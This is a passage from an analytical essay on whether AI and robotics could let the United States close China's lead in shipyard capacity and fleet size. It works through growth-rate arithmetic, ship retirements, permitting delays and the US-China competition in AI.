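Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year is worth four times the production. That would take the United States from trailing China in warships by a factor of 2.1 to leading by a factor of almost two, and the United States would keep that lead if China then grew at the same rate. Where China's lead is 232 to one, the same head start would still leave China ahead by 58 to one. The ships would also arrive late, because most of the American lead would consist of unfinished yards for the first few years.

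Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that an early lead could widen by itself, because growth might speed up as an economy gets bigger. But other countries can copy the leader's technology by taking apart robots they have bought, and hackers can steal designs. Forethought also points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to those factories, so many of the new machines would be built abroad. The leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

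A LessWrong commenter replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* puts more weight on the head start. The commenter argues that spying and copying happen at the speed of human organizations, and that a country with much better AI would move too quickly for others to follow. In the commenter's view, even a small country could win with a lead of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked or blockaded it. That argument works better for software than for shipyards, because a rival can photograph a dock from space and has years to respond before the first ship leaves it.

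The formula also omits a possible Chinese response, which is to use capable robots to fit out warships in merchant yards. Those yards have plenty of docks but few workers who can do this work, and robots could supply much of the labor. If both countries had such robots, the scarce resource would be docks, which China already has. AI could then push the warship ratio up from about two towards the much larger merchant ratio, at least until the United States had built new yards.

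### Why a fleet takes longer to catch up than a shipyard

Matching China's shipbuilding output would not quickly give the United States an equal fleet, because most of a navy's ships were built years earlier. The slide that Trevithick published projects 475 Chinese battle force ships in 2035, which is 158 to 170 more than the United States would have. If the US fleet gained ten ships a year on China's, it would take 16 to 17 years to catch up.

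A fleet of 311 ships that each serve for 35 years loses about nine a year to old age, so shipyards would have to deliver about 19 a year for the fleet to grow by ten. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans* calculates that the Navy needs 10 or 11 new ships a year for about 35 years to reach and keep a fleet of 355 or 381. In its 2025 budget, the Navy expected to receive ten ships and proposed retiring 19, ten of them early.

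This would take much less time if deliveries grew rapidly. Suppose deliveries start at ten ships a year and double every year, while nine old ships retire annually and China's fleet stays at 475.

| Year | Ships delivered | Net gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 40 | 31 | 43 |
| 4 | 80 | 71 | 114 |
| 5 | 160 | 151 | 265 |

The shortfall barely shrinks in the first two years, then disappears early in the fifth. The Navy would also need crews, missiles and bases for those ships, and training a ship's captain takes longer than building the ship would. AI crews would meet part of that need if the Navy trusted them.

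### Whether the first robots would build docks

The fast view is about total physical output, and docks are only one part of that. Forethought expects the first robots to specialize in making more robots, because that would be very profitable. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, so a new dock might cost more in the early years of an industrial explosion than it does now.

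Chip factories could also take priority over shipyards. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, one reader argued that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year would be difficult and might be the main limit on growth. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the equipment needed, but said he had not looked into it in detail. If the reader is right, companies will pay very high prices for machines and builders that can help finish a chip factory.

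It could make sense to delay work on docks and build robots first. If the number of robots doubled every year, one robot that spent three years helping to make more would leave eight to work on docks. A government that wanted as many docks as possible in ten years would therefore start with robots, but if it expected a war in four years, it would have to start digging immediately.

Shipyards would need relatively few robots. The next phase of work on Pearl Harbor's Dry Dock 5 needs just over 1,000 people a day. Binder assumes that one robot can replace about four full-time workers, so 250 robots could do that work, and 2,500 could do it at ten such docks. The submarine program is short of about 41 million hours of labor a year. Fewer than 6,000 robots could make that up if each worked 7,000 hours a year at human speed. The ten docks and the submarine program together would need under 0.1%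 of ten million robots, and Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AGI.

The Navy could therefore get enough labor without an industrial explosion if it had priority to buy a few thousand robots that could really do a pipefitter's job. Heavy cranes, pile drivers and gear-cutting machines would be harder to get, because everyone else would want them too.

A government with that many robots might also choose to build weapons other than warships. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce its rivals in everything from artillery shells to drones. Factories could make large numbers of drones and missiles while the first new shipyard was still under construction.

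### Permits in a crisis

Binder's fastest estimates assume that AGI eliminates all the time spent on regulation. That assumption matters a lot. Dry Dock 5 took almost ten years, including 58 months for planning, design, permits and contracts. Cutting those 58 months to 12 would reduce the total to about six years. If robots also halved the construction time, the dock would take three and a half years.

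A president could waive many of these rules in an emergency. But some of the 58 months went to taking soil samples, drawing up designs and raising money. Skipping the soil samples would be a mistake, because repairing a dock that leaked or shifted would take longer than drilling the samples.

Binder argues that regulation can delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, because a state or country that banned the robots would lose the business to its neighbors. That is convincing for factories, which companies can put almost anywhere. But shipyards need sheltered deep water, and repair docks for nuclear ships need a nuclear workforce nearby. Far fewer sites qualify, so a local dispute over one could delay a large part of the program.

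Waiving permits would also help the United States catch up only if China could not speed up by as much. China's docks have taken about four to six years, most of it spent on construction, so China has less paperwork to cut. Permitting is one of the few areas where the United States has more room to improve than China.

### Who would have the better AI and more robots

To recover quickly, the United States would have to get AGI first and keep its lead for longer than it takes to build a shipyard. Evidence on AI research suggests that China would contest any lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones. China also received nearly 70% of the AI patents granted in 2024–2025, although patent counts are a poor measure of quality. The United States has an advantage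 in the capital needed to train and run large AI systems.

The US government can try to slow the spread of American AI technology. According to Binder, it briefly put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, days after the release. But Lavelle cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a warning. R1 used a reasoning technique that OpenAI had only recently pioneered, and it nearly matched OpenAI's best model. The United States would probably need a lead of at least three or four years to rely on AI for parity at sea, and DeepSeek was only months behind.

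The other problem is that China's industrial base is already closer to the kind that could grow fastest. In Binder's calculations, the fastest-growing economy is concentrated in machinery, metals and construction, and the American economy would need several years to move in that direction. Asked how China would compare, Binder said he could not find reliable data but expected it to grow somewhat faster, because its production relies more on labor and less on expensive equipment. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, while Tesla is still aiming for a price of $20,000 for its full-size one.

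Even a small difference in growth rates would compound. If China doubled its output every 12 months and the United States every 14, China's lead would grow by about 10% a year. A lead of 2.1 to 1 in warship output would reach 3.4 to 1 after five years, even though American output would have grown almost twentyfold.

The United States could avoid some of this disadvantage by working with its allies. Forethought suggests that the most likely way for one side to outgrow the other is for America and its allies to extend their existing export controls and trade mainly among themselves. South Korea and Japan have docks, shipbuilders and robot makers. American AI could raise output in their yards without the years it takes to build a new yard, but Congress would have to let the Navy buy the ships.
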